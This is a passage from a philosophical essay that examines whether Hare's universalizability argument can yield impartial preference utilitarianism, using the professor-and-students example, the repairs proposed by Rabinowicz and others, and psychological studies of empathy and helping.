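Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued against Hare with the example of Socrates, who has decided to drink the hemlock although two of his friends want him not to. Socrates realizes that he would want the same if he were one of them, but this doesn't move him, because he thinks they fail to see that drinking it is the only virtuous thing to do. Rønnow-Rasmussen replies that Socrates can't appeal to a moral conviction in critical thinking, which allows only logic and non-moral facts. He adds that if Socrates had really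 put himself in his friends' position, he would already have acquired their wish for the case in which he is one of them. Pettit and Smith's Socrates only has a belief about what he would want, which on Hare's view falls short of what critical thinking requires.

The two sides mean different things by representing a wish. In one sense, the man with the drill fully represents his neighbour's wish if he accurately and vividly pictures her pain, her longing for it to stop and how strong that longing is. In the other sense, he must also want the pain to stop in the hypothetical case where he is in her place.

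If full representation includes having the wish, conditional reflection is true by definition. But then a man can know every fact about his neighbour and picture her state perfectly without fully representing it. Hare could call him ignorant, but he would have nothing left to find out, and nobody could correct him by describing the migraine again or by giving him one. And if we define an idealized agent as someone who fully represents everyone in this sense, we have included the preferences in the definition, so we can't claim to have discovered that knowledge would produce them.

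If full representation requires only an accurate picture, the principle is a substantial claim about how knowledge changes people. The claim may be true of severe pain, because most people who vividly imagine a migraine want not to have one. It seems false of the kind man who pictures himself as a sadist. Some would say he is irrational because he has the picture but lacks the corresponding wish. But he can explain why he rejects the wish, and the bookmaker can't exploit him for rejecting it.

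Hare's defenders have one good way to avoid the choice, which is to argue that nobody can picture a wish accurately without having it. A thought about a loud noise doesn't have to be loud, but a thought about a wish may have to include the wish. If I imagine longing for quiet and feel no pull towards quiet, perhaps I have imagined only someone who looks as if she longs for it. On this view, a person who tries to represent the neighbour's longing at full strength has to feel some of it himself, and if he represents it perfectly he will feel all of it.

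People do seem to use their own desires to understand those of others, but they don't have to keep the desires they take on. A novelist writing a murderer from the inside may feel his resentment and his excitement as he waits on the stairs, and for an hour she wants the victim to come home early. When she stops writing, she doesn't want the murder to succeed, even in the hypothetical case in which she is the murderer. If anything, she would want someone to stop her. Perhaps she never imagined him perfectly, and if she had, she couldn't have stopped wanting what he wants. But that is a guess about how imagination works, whereas Hare's claim was about the meaning of a word.

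### A God who knows every mind from within

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues in *Omnisubjectivity* (2013) that an all-knowing God must know what each conscious state of each creature is like from that creature's point of view. Part of her reason, which Mary's case also suggests, is that a God who knew our experiences only as facts about us would be missing something.

Zagzebski bases her account on human empathy. When a woman empathizes with a friend who is terrified of flying, she takes up something like his terror from his point of view. She knows it is a copy of his, and she isn't afraid of the plane herself. Zagzebski's God does this perfectly for every state of every creature. He can grasp a sadist's delight from within without delighting in cruelty, and an atheist's certainty that there is no God without sharing it.

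If a being like Zagzebski's God is possible, then a mind can have complete experiential knowledge without adopting the aims of those it knows. Her God would also be good, but believers have traditionally counted goodness as a separate attribute. A being with the same grasp of every mind but no goodness would know just as well what a migraine is like. Anyone who thinks such knowledge must bring benevolence has to show that this second being is impossible.

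A defender of Hare can doubt that the copies are accurate. A person in despair can see nothing beyond it, which is part of what despair is like, but a God who holds despair as a copy always sees beyond it. Terror may also be less terrifying to someone who knows that it isn't his. If accuracy requires losing this detachment, God would have to despair completely and share an atheist's certainty that God doesn't exist. Few people would accept that as a condition of perfect knowledge. Preferences cause less trouble than beliefs, because each of Hare's conditional preferences is about a different case, so a single mind could hold them all without contradiction.

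### Whether one judge could take in many lives

Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) raises a further problem for a human being who tried to know other lives this well. Rosati criticizes theories on which a person's good is whatever she would want for herself if fully informed about the lives open to her. To compare those lives, she would need to know what each is like for the person living it, which depends on that person's character. Life in a convent may be peaceful for a patient believer and unbearable for someone restless, so a restless woman who imagined herself there as she is now would learn little about the life she might lead as a believer.

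Rosati doubts that one person could take up all these perspectives and still be the same judge. A woman can't be patient and restless at once. If she tries the lives one after another, she has to remember each one with the character that belongs to the next, and as a gambler she may remember the peace of the convent as boredom. She will also have changed by the end, and if her years as a nun and a gambler have shaped what she cares about, it isn't clear why her verdict should settle what is good for the woman she was at the start. But if she keeps her original character throughout, she has not really seen the other lives from the inside.

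Sobel helps with part of this by distinguishing what an archangel would do in our place from what he would advise us to do as we are. Suppose I am deciding whether to spend the evening with a troubled friend who will heap abuse on me. An archangel would put up with it and comfort him. I would lose my temper and make him feel worse, so an archangel might well advise me to stay at home. On the advice model, the judge need not resemble me, but his advice will still depend on what he wants for me and my friend after he has taken in both our lives.

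Rosati was writing about the different lives one person could lead. Different people's lives vary even more, and Hare's argument requires one agent to hold conditional preferences that match all of theirs, alongside his original preference. People can do this to some extent. A nurse can learn a great deal about what it is like to be old and frightened without losing track of who she is or what she cares about, because she keeps a certain distance from her patients' states of mind, as a novelist does when writing a murderer. An agent who did the same for everyone could remain a single judge, but that distance would also let him know what someone wants without wanting it himself.

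## Whether imagined role swaps yield equal concern for actual people

If conditional reflection is true despite its difficulties, anyone who fully knows what another person wants acquires an equally strong wish about the case in which he is that person. He still has to take the third step, wanting something for the actual other person, and the fourth, weighing that person's wishes equally with his own. Hare thought that universalizability would lead a person to take both steps.

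The professor who would like to cycle to work is a good test. It is a sunny morning, and the two waiting students, John and Mary, would rather he drove. Rabinowicz, whose example this is, writes the professor's preference as +4, John's as −3 and Mary's as −2, where a plus sign means that someone is in favour of the cycling. Once the professor has fully represented both students, he has three preferences of his own:

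- As things are, he wants to cycle (+4).
- For the case in which he is John, he wants the professor not to cycle (−3).
- For the case in which he is Mary, he wants the professor not to cycle (−2).

### Why the three preferences do not clash

Hare thought that the professor could now settle the matter as he would any conflict among his own wishes. But in an ordinary conflict, the wishes concern the same action in the same situation. If the professor wants to cycle because it's sunny and to drive because his knee is bad, he will frustrate one wish whatever he does. His three preferences about the students concern three different situations, and only one of them is actual. If he cycles, he gets what he wants in the actual situation, and he doesn't frustrate his preference about being John, because he isn't John. Similarly, a woman who wants an umbrella if it rains and sunglasses if it doesn't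 can take the sunglasses on a dry day without having any conflict to resolve.

The philosopher G. F. Schueler pointed this out in 1984, as did Persson in 1989. Rabinowicz calls it the no-conflict problem. Making the students' wishes stronger would not solve it. If John were desperate to be on time for a hospital appointment and his preference had a strength of 300, the professor would acquire an equally strong preference about the case in which he is John, but the professor could still cycle without frustrating it.

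Universalizability does limit the moral judgments the professor can make. If he judges that he ought to cycle, he must also prescribe cycling for the cases in which he is John or Mary, and he has preferences against cycling in those cases. So if he wants to make a moral judgment, he needs a single verdict for all three cases. But "cycle in all three" and "drive in all three" both meet this requirement. Hare's defenders have to explain how the professor gets from +4, −3 and −2 to one verdict, and why that verdict should give everybody's wishes equal weight.

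### Extending one preference at a time

Hare's own method, which he used in his example of the motorist and the bicycle, was to take a preference about one case and try extending it to the other. If only John is waiting, the professor's preference for cycling (+4) outweighs his preference against it in the case where he is John (−3), so he can prescribe cycling in both cases, as preference utilitarianism would.

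The method fails when Mary is waiting too. The professor's +4 outweighs the −3 in the case where he is John and the −2 in the case where he is Mary. He can therefore prescribe cycling for all three cases, even though the students' preferences against it add up to 5. The opposing preferences cannot "join forces", as Rabinowicz puts it, because each is weighed against the professor's separately. The result would be the same with fifty students who each had a preference of −3. Persson had made the same point with a driver and two cyclists who all want one parking space.

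Under this method, the strongest single preference wins, whoever has it. If Mary had minded waiting with a strength of 5, the professor would have had to drive. Some people think we should decide certain questions this way. They believe, for example, that no number of mild headaches could outweigh one person's death. So a person can ignore who has which preference without adding the preferences together, and Hare needed a reason for adding them.

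### Putting all the roles into one world

Hare replied to Persson in 1989 that the professor could imagine a single world in which he occupies all the roles, one after another. According to Rønnow-Rasmussen, Hare asked his readers to suppose that episodes in people's lives recur long after those people have ceased to exist, and that in later rounds one has somebody else's role. This assumes that a person could still be himself after a complete break in body and mind, which many philosophers deny. Rønnow-Rasmussen makes the more serious objection that the preferences still don't conflict. If the professor is himself on one morning, John on another and Mary on a third, he can want whoever is the professor at the time to cycle on the first morning and drive on the other two, but his original question was about a single morning.

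Some roles differ so much that it is hard to imagine one person occupying them even in turn. Hare suggested treating these situations as vivid dreams. In *Odwracanie ról* ("Role Reversals"), Rabinowicz (2010) answers with the example of someone who dreams of being in prison and longs to get out. When the dreamer thinks about the dream while awake, he needn't want his release in it nearly as much, since it is only a dream. Conditional reflection would then no longer give him a preference of the right strength. Hare held that only experiences matter and that they can be as strong in a dream as in waking life. But the claim that only experiences matter is disputed, and Hare's argument was supposed to need only logic and facts.

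The philosopher Krzysztof Saja proposed that the professor suppose all three situations are real. Rabinowicz replies that the preferences would still concern different situations, and that the professor knows the supposition is false. He also doubts that a verdict about a world where people swap roles would apply to ours. If everyone in a group takes a turn in a role where they can make a sacrifice for the others, it may be fair to demand it of each person, because the others will make it too. It is less clear that we can demand it when only one person will ever be in that role.

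### Pretending not to know who one is

Persson had suggested a different repair. The professor acquires his three preferences as before, then pretends not to know which of the three situations is actual and treats them as equally likely. Cycling now gives him a one-in-three chance each of satisfying a preference of strength 4, frustrating one of strength 3, and frustrating one of strength 2. The expected value of cycling is (4 − 3 − 2) ÷ 3, or −1/3, so he drives.

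This gives the utilitarian answer for any number of people. But the professor knows that he is the professor. Hare wanted moral thinking to use all the available facts, and Persson himself admitted that it was odd to add a premise that requires people to ignore some of them. Rabinowicz sums up the objection as "pretence in, pretence out", meaning that a person who only pretends to accept a premise has no reason to actually accept the conclusion. He also doubts that anyone could manage the pretence while deciding what to do. The professor can't ask whether he ought to get on his bicycle while supposing that he may be one of the people waiting for him.

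The result also depends heavily on the equal chances. If the professor pretended to be 98 per cent sure that he was himself, and gave 1 per cent each to being John and being Mary, cycling would have an expected value of 3.87. He has learned nothing about the students that gives him a reason to use one third instead. Persson chose equal chances because they give everyone equal weight, so in his repaired argument the fourth step is a premise.

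### The smallest change that makes the preferences uniform

In 1996, Rabinowicz and Bertil Strömberg proposed a repair that involved no pretence. They adopted Hare's idea that to prescribe something is to prefer it. A professor who wants a universal prescription therefore needs the same preference about all three situations, so he has to change his (+4, −3, −2) into some (x, x, x). They proposed that he change his preferences as little as possible.

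To find the smallest change, he needs a measure of how far apart two sets of preferences are. Rabinowicz and Strömberg used Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line distance of school geometry. The distance from (+4, −3, −2) to (x, x, x) is the square root of

(4 − x)² + (−3 − x)² + (−2 − x)².

The sum of squares is smallest, about 28.7, when x is the average of the three numbers, −1/3. If the professor extended his +4 to every case, the sum would be 85, and if he adopted John's −3 throughout, it would be 50. So he ends up with a weak preference against cycling, (−1/3, −1/3, −1/3), and he drives. Since his three preferences match those of the three people in strength, averaging his own gives the same result as averaging theirs.

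The idea of making the smallest change comes from theories of belief. A person who must give up some beliefs should give up as few as possible, because he thinks they are all true and loses something with each one he gives up. Rabinowicz concedes that this reason doesn't apply to preferences unless preferences are beliefs about what is valuable, which he doubts. He suggests that large changes of preference may simply be harder to bring about than small ones. That might explain why a lazy professor would stop at −1/3, but it has little bearing on what he ought to do.

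Other ways of measuring distance also give different answers. City-block distance adds up the differences without squaring them. Another measure is the largest single difference. Rabinowicz compares the three measures on a second set of preferences, (+6, 0, −3), whose average is 1. The last column of the table shows the results of the same measures for the professor.

| What the change keeps smallest | Result for (+6, 0, −3) | Result for (+4, −3, −2) |
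|---|---|---|
| The squared differences, added up (Euclidean) | +1 | −1/3 |
| The plain differences, added up (city-block) | 0 | −2 |
| The largest single difference | +1.5 | +0.5 |

Under city-block distance, the closest value is the middle number. In the first example the result would still be 0 if the +6 were +600, so the strength of the strongest wish makes no difference. With only two people, this measure gives no single answer. If their preferences are +3 and −2, every value from −2 to +3 is equally close. If the measure counts only the largest difference, the closest value is halfway between the two extremes. For the professor that is +0.5, so he should cycle after all. His verdict therefore depends on which measure he uses, and he can't learn which one is right by knowing John and Mary better.

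Rabinowicz is puzzled that Euclidean distance is the measure that gives the utilitarian result, and says he wishes he knew why. This measure squares differences, which gives large ones disproportionate weight, so the method tends to avoid leaving any one person very far from what he wants. This looks like a concern for fairness, whereas utilitarians care only about the total.

All three measures treat the situations alike. Rabinowicz and Strömberg ruled out any measure that favours the actual situation, because they thought it would go against the spirit of universalizability. But suppose that the professor counts changes to his preference about the actual situation three times as heavily as the others. The closest uniform preference is then +1.4, and he cycles. He still has the same preference about every case. He could defend the extra weight with a principle that doesn't mention any particular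 person: whoever has to make a journey may count his own wish about it three times. He would have to accept this principle in the cases where he is John or Mary and somebody else has the bicycle, and he may be willing to.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar doubt about Hare. Someone who prescribes for every role has to give some weight to the preferences he would have in each, but Hare needed him to weight them all equally. The encyclopedia questions how Hare could prove that the logic of "ought" and "I" requires this. Rabinowicz and Strömberg get equal weights by choosing a measure that assigns them.

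### Extending every preference at once

Daniel Elstein suggested to Rabinowicz a repair that stays closer to Hare. The professor extends all three preferences to all three situations at the same time. About the actual situation he now has a preference of +4 for cycling and preferences of −3 and −2 against it, and he has the same three preferences about the case in which he is John and the case in which he is Mary. Since each set concerns a single situation, its members really do conflict. He balances them in the usual way, gets 4 − 3 − 2 = −1 in every case, and drives. (The result is −1 and not −1/3 because he has added the preferences instead of averaging them, which makes no difference to what he should do.)

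For a moment the professor seems to accept both that he ought to cycle and that he ought not to. Rabinowicz explains that these judgments are *pro tanto*, meaning that each is about what he ought to do as far as one consideration goes. A person can think she ought to visit her aunt because she promised, and ought to stay at home because she has a cold, and then decide which matters more. As far as Rabinowicz knows, Hare never considered moral judgments that keep their weight even when outweighed.

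If Elstein's method works, it supplies the third step. The professor starts with a wish about the case in which he is John and ends with a wish about this morning, when John is a student in a corridor. But it is hard to say why he should extend the wish. He wants a final verdict that covers all three cases, but it doesn't follow that everything he considers on the way must cover all three. A manager who has to set one closing time for five shops may want the shop by the station to stay open late without wishing even slightly that the others would. Rabinowicz admits he doesn't know how to justify this part of the method, though he finds it somewhat less question-begging than revising the preferences.

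The professor must also extend the students' preferences to the actual situation at full strength. If he extended them at half strength, he would have +4 against −1.5 and −1, and he would cycle. So Elstein's method also includes the fourth step.

### One situation seen from different places

Zeno Vendler thought no repair was needed. He argued that when the professor imagines being John, he imagines the actual situation from another point of view, not a different situation, as Hare had assumed. The corridor, the clock and the people in it are unchanged. In Vendler's words, "I do not touch the world: I merely switch perspectives on it" (quoted by Rabinowicz). Vendler drew on Hume's observation that a person who examines his own experiences never finds an experience of an "I" among them. He concluded that someone who imagines John's experiences has no "I" to move into John's body.

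If this is right, all the professor's preferences are about this morning, and they conflict. John's impatience gives the professor a preference against cycling in the same situation in which he wants to cycle, so in taking the second step he also takes the third.

Hare rejected this help, insisting in his reply to Vendler that a world in which he was Napoleon would be a different world from ours, though not in its universal properties. He thought he could even consider being a stove or a mountain, but saw no point in it, since he couldn't care what happened to him if he became one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that my being Napoleon is a situation at all. If it were an ordinary possible situation, I should be free to take any attitude towards it, yet Hare held that I am logically required to side with Napoleon.

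Rabinowicz finds Vendler's view very attractive but thinks it makes things worse for Hare. The professor can weigh John's preference against his own only if he acquires a matching preference, and for that he needs conditional reflection, which Rabinowicz bases on self-concern. On Vendler's account, the professor is imagining John, not himself in John's position, so his self-concern gives him no reason to adopt John's wishes. This opens a gap at the second step, although Vendler's view closes the one at the third.

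Saja answered that self-concern extends to anyone we imagine being as "I", so whoever imagines being John in this way already cares about him. Rabinowicz thinks this is too easy. A man has good reason to care about situations he could get into. For example, he carries a phone in case he breaks his leg and needs help. Evolution would favour such foresight, perhaps even about events he wrongly thinks impossible. Since "I" usually refers to the person he cares about most, the word also tends to arouse his concern when he uses it to imagine being someone else. But this is a habit, and he can resist it. Rabinowicz imagines a thief who says, without contradicting himself, that he would take the theft very hard if he were his victim, Jones, but that he doesn't care about Jones.

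Rabinowicz concludes that Vendler's proposal helps Hare only if putting oneself in another person's place is the same as sympathizing with him. Saja suggested that the thief's understanding differs from the kind Hare had in mind, because the thief merely knows what Jones would feel, as an observer might, and hasn't imagined feeling it himself. Rabinowicz doubts that anyone can understand another person's feelings so well without putting himself in that person's place, so he thinks some people do exactly what Hare asks and feel no sympathy.

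### Everyone's wishes in a single agent

Suppose the professor has acquired all three preferences about this morning. Hare would have him treat them like conflicting wishes of his own and act on whichever side is stronger. Bernard Williams objected to this in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*. He used the name "World Agent" for a being that takes on everyone's preferences as its own, and thought that any real person with so many conflicting projects would be in serious trouble. Such a person would need a way to judge which of his wishes were worth satisfying, and adding up their strengths would not give him one.

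The objection is partly about how people handle their own conflicts. When the professor can't decide between his bad knee and the sunshine, he may well just compare how much he cares about each. But a man who wants both to ruin his brother and to make peace with him usually asks which wish he can respect, not which is stronger. The World Agent would have both the butcher's pride in his trade and the vegetarian's horror of it, but no outlook of its own from which to judge between them.

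Hare could reply that the agent should weigh wishes by strength alone, because ranking other people's wishes by its own values would give it a special say, which he considered a kind of egoism. It is reasonable to want an impartial judge to avoid this. But Hare used the familiar case of conflict within one person to explain why we should add up the wishes of several people. If people don't settle their own serious conflicts by strength alone, that case doesn't explain why we should, and only someone who already wants to be impartial has a reason to decide as the World Agent does.

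The American political philosopher John Rawls made a related objection. He argued that utilitarians apply to a whole society the way of choosing that is rational for one person, and so don't take seriously the distinction between persons. A woman who puts up with the dentist's drill is herself spared a toothache later, but if the professor cycles, Mary waits in the corridor while he gets the sunshine.

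Gibbard (2006), in *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, answers Rawls by imagining two people, Ida and Jay, and two ways of arranging their society. Under arrangement A, Ida's life goes well to degree 9 and Jay's to degree 1. Under arrangement B, the figures are 5 and 3. If we start from B, moving to A takes 2 from Jay to give 4 to Ida, and we may protest that nobody should sacrifice Jay for her. But if we start from A, moving to B takes 4 from Ida to give 2 to Jay, and we can make the same protest on her behalf. We need a starting point to say who loses, and the fact that Ida and Jay are separate people doesn't supply one. People's intuitions are unreliable here too. People just given a coffee mug tend to refuse to trade it for a chocolate bar, and those given the bar tend to refuse to trade it for the mug.

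Gibbard's answer works against anyone who thinks the separateness of persons refutes utilitarianism by itself, but it doesn't give Ida a reason to care about Jay's 1 or 3 as much as her own 9 or 5.

### Whether one person's 4 is more than another's 3

All these sums assume that the professor's 4 and John's 3 are on the same scale. If John's wish really had a strength of only 1.5, the total would be +0.5 in favour of cycling.

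Economists usually measure the strength of a person's preferences by the risks he would take. In an example from Gibbard, a man would accept at most a one-in-a-million risk of being killed by a car to get a chocolate bar from a shop across the road. The bar is then worth a millionth as much to him as avoiding death. With this method, we can compare his preferences with one another, but not with anybody else's. If we multiplied all of John's numbers by ten, they would fit his choices just as well, but his preference against the cycling would now be −30.

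Hare's method doesn't solve this problem. As Rønnow-Rasmussen describes it, the professor would acquire a preference as strong as John's and compare it with his own, just as he compares his wish for sunshine with his wish to spare his knee. But this works only if the acquired preference is as strong as John's, and the professor was trying to find out how strong John's preference is compared with his own. If he tends to underrate other people's impatience, he will acquire a preference that is too weak, and he won't notice the error by introspection.

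There may not always be a fact about whose preference is stronger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests this may be so when one person feels like doing something but, for no compelling reason, doesn't do it, and another does it without having been aware of any wish to. An idealized agent could know everything about both people and still be unable to say how strong each preference is. This difficulty affects anyone who wants to weigh wishes equally. In practice, though, we make rough comparisons all the time, and few people would doubt that a migraine matters more to the neighbour than the shelves do to the man with the drill.

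### Harsanyi's equal chances

Two other arguments for impartiality do not depend on the claim that a person must share the wishes he knows about. In the 1950s Harsanyi, from whom Persson borrowed the idea of equal chances, asked which rules a person would choose if he had an equal chance of being anyone in the society. Under Gibbard's arrangement A, a person with an even chance of being Ida or Jay can expect (9 + 1) ÷ 2, or 5. Under B he can expect (5 + 3) ÷ 2, or 4. If he is choosing for his own benefit, he chooses A, which has the larger total. Harsanyi proved that, given equal chances, anyone whose preferences meet the standard conditions of decision theory will choose the arrangement with the larger total.

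Harsanyi's chooser needs to care only about himself. He must know what each person's life would be like without knowing which life is his. An idealized agent who knows everything also knows which life is his, so he can use Harsanyi's test only by setting that knowledge aside. Ida could know every detail of Jay's life under A and still be glad that she is Ida.

The argument also faces a difficulty that conditional reflection was supposed to remove. Gibbard supposes that 4 of Ida's 9 units under A come from having a big funeral, which she wants but would not get under B. (When he lived in Ghana, people told him that big funerals mattered a great deal to them.) Jay doesn't care about funerals. He understands that he would want one if he were Ida, but he sees no benefit in it, since he wouldn't be there to enjoy it. So when Jay considers being Ida, he values her life at 5 under either arrangement.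 His expectation is then 3 under A and 4 under B, so he chooses B, while Ida chooses A. Hare's view implies that Jay could not fully know Ida's wish and remain indifferent to her funeral. If Hare is wrong, two people with equal chances of being anyone can still disagree, and we need some other account of what is good for Ida.

In a second theorem, Harsanyi dropped the assumption of equal chances. He assumed that what is better for each individual and what is morally better both meet the standard conditions of decision theory. He also assumed that if one prospect is better than another for every individual, it is morally better. He proved from these assumptions that the moral value of an outcome is a weighted sum of how good it is for each person.

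The weights need not be equal. Suppose the +4, −3 and −2 measure how good or bad the professor's cycling would be for each of the three people. If he gave his own good a weight of 3 and each student's a weight of 1, he would satisfy all the assumptions, and the total would be 12 − 3 − 2 = +7 in favour of cycling. To get utilitarianism, Harsanyi had to add that morality treats everyone alike, which assumes the fourth step.

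### What people would have agreed to

Gibbard starts from a wish he thinks many people share, to live with others on terms that nobody could reasonably reject. He takes this wording from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. He thinks a complaint about an established practice looks unreasonable if the person complaining would have agreed to the practice for his own benefit before he knew how it would affect him.

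He tests this on a hard case. Two canoes capsize in rapids, with a father on each bank. Each father's two children are in the canoe farther from him. Each has time to save either both of the children near him or one of his own. If both fathers go for their own children, each loses one, but all four children survive if each father saves the two nearest him. Even fathers who cared only about their own children would have good reason to agree in advance to save as many children as possible.

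They would also have reason to agree if only one of them were going to be on the bank and neither knew which. Suppose the man on the bank would have one of his own children in the far canoe and both of the other man's in the near one. The absent father loses both his children if the rule is to save one's own, and the father on the bank loses one if the rule is to save as many as possible. Since each man is equally likely to be in either position, he can expect to lose one child under the first rule and half a child under the second.

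When the agreement has to be kept, one of the men is standing on the bank watching his daughter in the water. He can tell himself that the other man would have done the same for him. Gibbard admits that this thought may not be enough to motivate him, and that it fails altogether if the other man would have broken the agreement. For most of his argument, Gibbard assumes that everyone keeps to the terms, an assumption he calls a severe limitation.

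Gibbard also argues that a reasonable agreement would give everyone a common set of goals. People who pursue separate goals will sometimes end up with a result that is worse by everyone's standards than one they could have had, as when two fathers each swim for their own child. He grants that this doesn't settle how the common goals should weigh one person against another, or even whether they should be based on the sum of what is good for each person.

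Gibbard's argument depends less than Hare's on what people know about each other's experiences. The fathers don't need to picture each other's grief, and picturing it would not replace the agreement. More knowledge could even remove a reason to agree, since a man who knew that his own children would never go near the river would gain nothing by promising to save other people's. Gibbard can reply that this man would have agreed before he knew, but that will move only someone who already wants to live on terms that others can't reasonably reject. Gibbard doesn't claim that a person without this wish has overlooked a fact. He treats whether to have it as a question about how to live, and addresses his argument to people who already have it.

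## What studies of empathy and shared experience show

Gibbard addressed his argument to people who already want to live with others on reasonable terms. Psychologists have studied whether people who learn about someone's suffering tend to start wanting to relieve it. Their results bear on the psychological claim that people who represent another person's experience tend to come to care about that person and treat her fairly.

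Most of the experiments concern either the first step, representing another person's experience, or the third, wanting something for the actual other person. Researchers rarely test the second step by itself, because they usually record how people treat someone else, not what they would want if they were that person. Psychologists call imagining another person's thoughts and feelings "perspective taking". They use "empathic concern" to mean a feeling for someone in need, such as compassion or tenderness. This differs from what Hume called sympathy, since a woman can feel tender towards a frightened child without being frightened herself.

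### Helping when it is easy to leave

The psychologist C. Daniel Batson has long argued that empathic concern makes people want to help others for the others' sake. In *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (National Humanities Center, 2009), he reports that he and other researchers had tested this view for 35 years and found "quite strong support" for it. *Evidence for Altruism* (Batson and Shaw, 1991) describes the rival view, which psychologists had long taken for granted, that people help others only to benefit themselves. On this view, a man might comfort a crying child just because the crying upsets him.

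If that is why people help, they should help less when they can simply walk away. *Empathy, Altruism, and Group Identification* describes a 1981 experiment in which Batson and his colleagues tested this. Women watched on a monitor as a young woman called Elaine appeared to receive uncomfortable electric shocks. Elaine was fictional, but the women didn't know that. To arouse empathy in some of the women, the experimenters told them that Elaine's values and interests were very similar to their own. They told the others that hers were very different. Elaine seemed especially sensitive to the shocks, and the experimenters asked each woman to take them in her place. Some of the women could leave if they refused, while the rest would have to stay and keep watching.

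*The Development of Altruism with Special Reference to Human Relationships* gives the proportions who agreed to help:

| What the women believed about Elaine | Free to leave | Had to stay and watch |
|---|---|---|
| She was similar to them | 91% | 82% |
| She was different from them | 18% | 64% |

These percentages are what groups of 11 would produce, in which case the gap between 91 and 82 per cent is a single person.

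The women who thought Elaine was like them helped about as often whether or not they could leave. This suggests that they wanted to spare Elaine and not just to stop feeling upset, so they had taken the third step. Most of those who thought she was different left when they could, although they had watched the same shocks. The two groups differed only in what they believed about her values and interests, which don't affect how much a shock hurts. This result illustrates the Humean view well. Hare's defenders can answer that the women pictured Elaine's pain more fully when they thought she was like them, and the helping rates don't show whether they did.

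Some critics doubt that even the helpful women were altruistic. *Does empathy lead to anything more than superficial helping?* argues that people make real sacrifices for others because of "self-other overlap", seeing the other person as partly oneself. The critics don't count this as an altruistic motive, and they think empathy alone leads to superficial helping at best. On their account, the women who took Elaine's shocks were a little like someone who helps others because he accepts Zuboff's view that there is only one subject of experience. The difference in motive might not matter to Elaine, but people feel this overlap with only a few others, so it would make someone impartial only if he felt it equally with everyone.

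### Imagining another's feelings or one's own

In 1997, Batson, Early and Salvarani compared two ways of putting oneself in another person's place. As *Emotion regulation of others’ positive and negative emotions* recounts, participants listened to a radio interview with a person in serious need. One group tried to stay objective and detached, another imagined how the person felt, and a third imagined how they themselves would feel in that situation. Both groups that imagined feelings felt more empathy than the objective group and were more motivated to help. But those who imagined themselves in the situation also felt more personal distress than either of the other groups.

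Hare's deliberator also imagines being in the other person's place, but with that person's character and wishes, whereas these listeners kept their own. Still, this is the closest these instructions come to a role swap. The distress it causes only partly supports Hare's view, because a listener can relieve it either by helping the person or by turning off the radio.

Batson's group later tested whether imagining another person's position makes people act better. Participants divided two tasks, one more desirable than the other, between themselves and someone else. Those who imagined themselves in the other person's situation were no more likely to give that person the better task than those who imagined nothing, but those who imagined the other person's feelings were more likely to do so. So the gap between the second step and the third appears in ordinary volunteers as well as in the torturer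 who says he would hate to be his victim. The volunteers apparently pictured themselves with the worse task and then kept the better one. The stakes were low, though, and people might behave differently if the other person faced real suffering.

Seeing others' physical pain may be especially likely to cause distress instead of concern. *Subliminal perception of others' physical pain induces personal distress* cites Batson's suggestion that people tend to feel distress at others' physical pain and empathic concern at their social pain, such as grief. The paper's own experiments fit his suggestion for physical pain that people perceive without awareness. This adds to the doubts about Pearce's hope that a being which felt every pain it saw would be kind.

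### What trying to imagine adds

When people told to imagine a distressed person's situation report more concern than people told to stay objective, either imagining has raised concern or staying objective has lowered it. To find out which, researchers need a third group that gets no instructions. *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?* (McAuliffe, Carter and Berhane, 2020) collects 177 results from 85 papers, some of which included such a group. The participants, mostly college students, learned about a distressed person whom the experimenters presented as real, then rated how compassionate, tender or sympathetic they felt.

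In a meta-analysis by McAuliffe and colleagues, people who imagined another person's feelings reported 0.68 standard deviations more concern than people who tried to stay objective, which puts the average person in the first group above about three quarters of the second. Compared with people given no instructions, those who imagined the other person's feelings reported only 0.08 standard deviations more concern, a difference too small to rule out chance, and those who tried to stay objective reported 0.45 less. So most of the difference between the first two groups came from the objective group holding back concern. The result held up under most of the methods the researchers used to correct for unpublished studies. They found only three studies that compared imagining oneself in the situation with having no instructions, so they didn't combine them.

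Part of this evidence supports Hare's defenders. People seem to respond to suffering without being asked, and to need effort not to. In a 2018 experiment that McAuliffe and colleagues cite, 166 people given no instructions rated their concern at 5.67 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7. People who were trying to stay objective still averaged 5.07. But trying harder to imagine somebody's suffering seems to add little to the concern people already feel.

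In a later experiment, 303 college students read about people with fairly mild problems, and trying to take those people's perspective still made no difference to concern. This makes it less likely that perspective-taking had no effect in the earlier studies only because the people in the stories were in such terrible trouble that readers could hardly have felt more concern.

The evidence about helping is mixed. In a preregistered replication of an early experiment by Fultz and colleagues, with 280 undergraduates, instructions to take someone's perspective did not significantly change how much people helped. Participants who felt more empathy did help more, but perhaps because kind people tend both to feel more empathy and to help more. *Experimentally Induced Empathy Has No Impact on Generosity* used the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide some money and the other has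 to accept it. The researchers used a common perspective-taking exercise to raise the first player's empathy. They expected this to increase giving, a prediction they called "almost trite", but it had no effect on how much players gave.

People's beliefs about the suffering seem to matter more reliably. In an experiment from *Neural mechanisms of modulations of empathy and altruism*, experimenters showed 60 participants photographs of 16 faces showing pain and told them that these were patients with a disease. The participants rated each patient's pain and decided how much of a small bonus to donate, up to ¥2. When the experimenters then weakened the participants' belief that the patients were in pain, both the ratings and the donations fell. As with Alfred and his puppy, a fact affects a concern that the person already has, which Humeans can readily accept.

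### Concern for one person at others' expense

The fourth step is to give everyone's wishes equal weight, and empathy for one person can make this harder. *Immorality From Empathy-Induced Altruism* (Batson, 1995) reports two experiments in which participants made a decision that affected several other people's welfare. In one, participants learned about a child called Sheri Summers who was on a waiting list for help. They could move her into a group that would get help immediately, although this was unfair to the children ahead of her. Participants who had been led to feel empathy for Sheri, and so had taken the third step, were more likely to move her up.

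Hare's defenders have a good reply. They can say that the participants were unfair because they had imagined only Sheri, and so knew her better than the other children. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman who has imagined Sheri's life in detail cares about Sheri's wait with a strength of 8. She cares about the waits of the three children ahead of Sheri with a strength of only 2 each, because to her they are just places on a list. Her concern for Sheri outweighs her concern for the other three by 8 to 6, so she moves Sheri up. If she had imagined all four children equally well, she might have cared about each child's wait with a strength of 8, and she would have left Sheri in place by 24 to 8.

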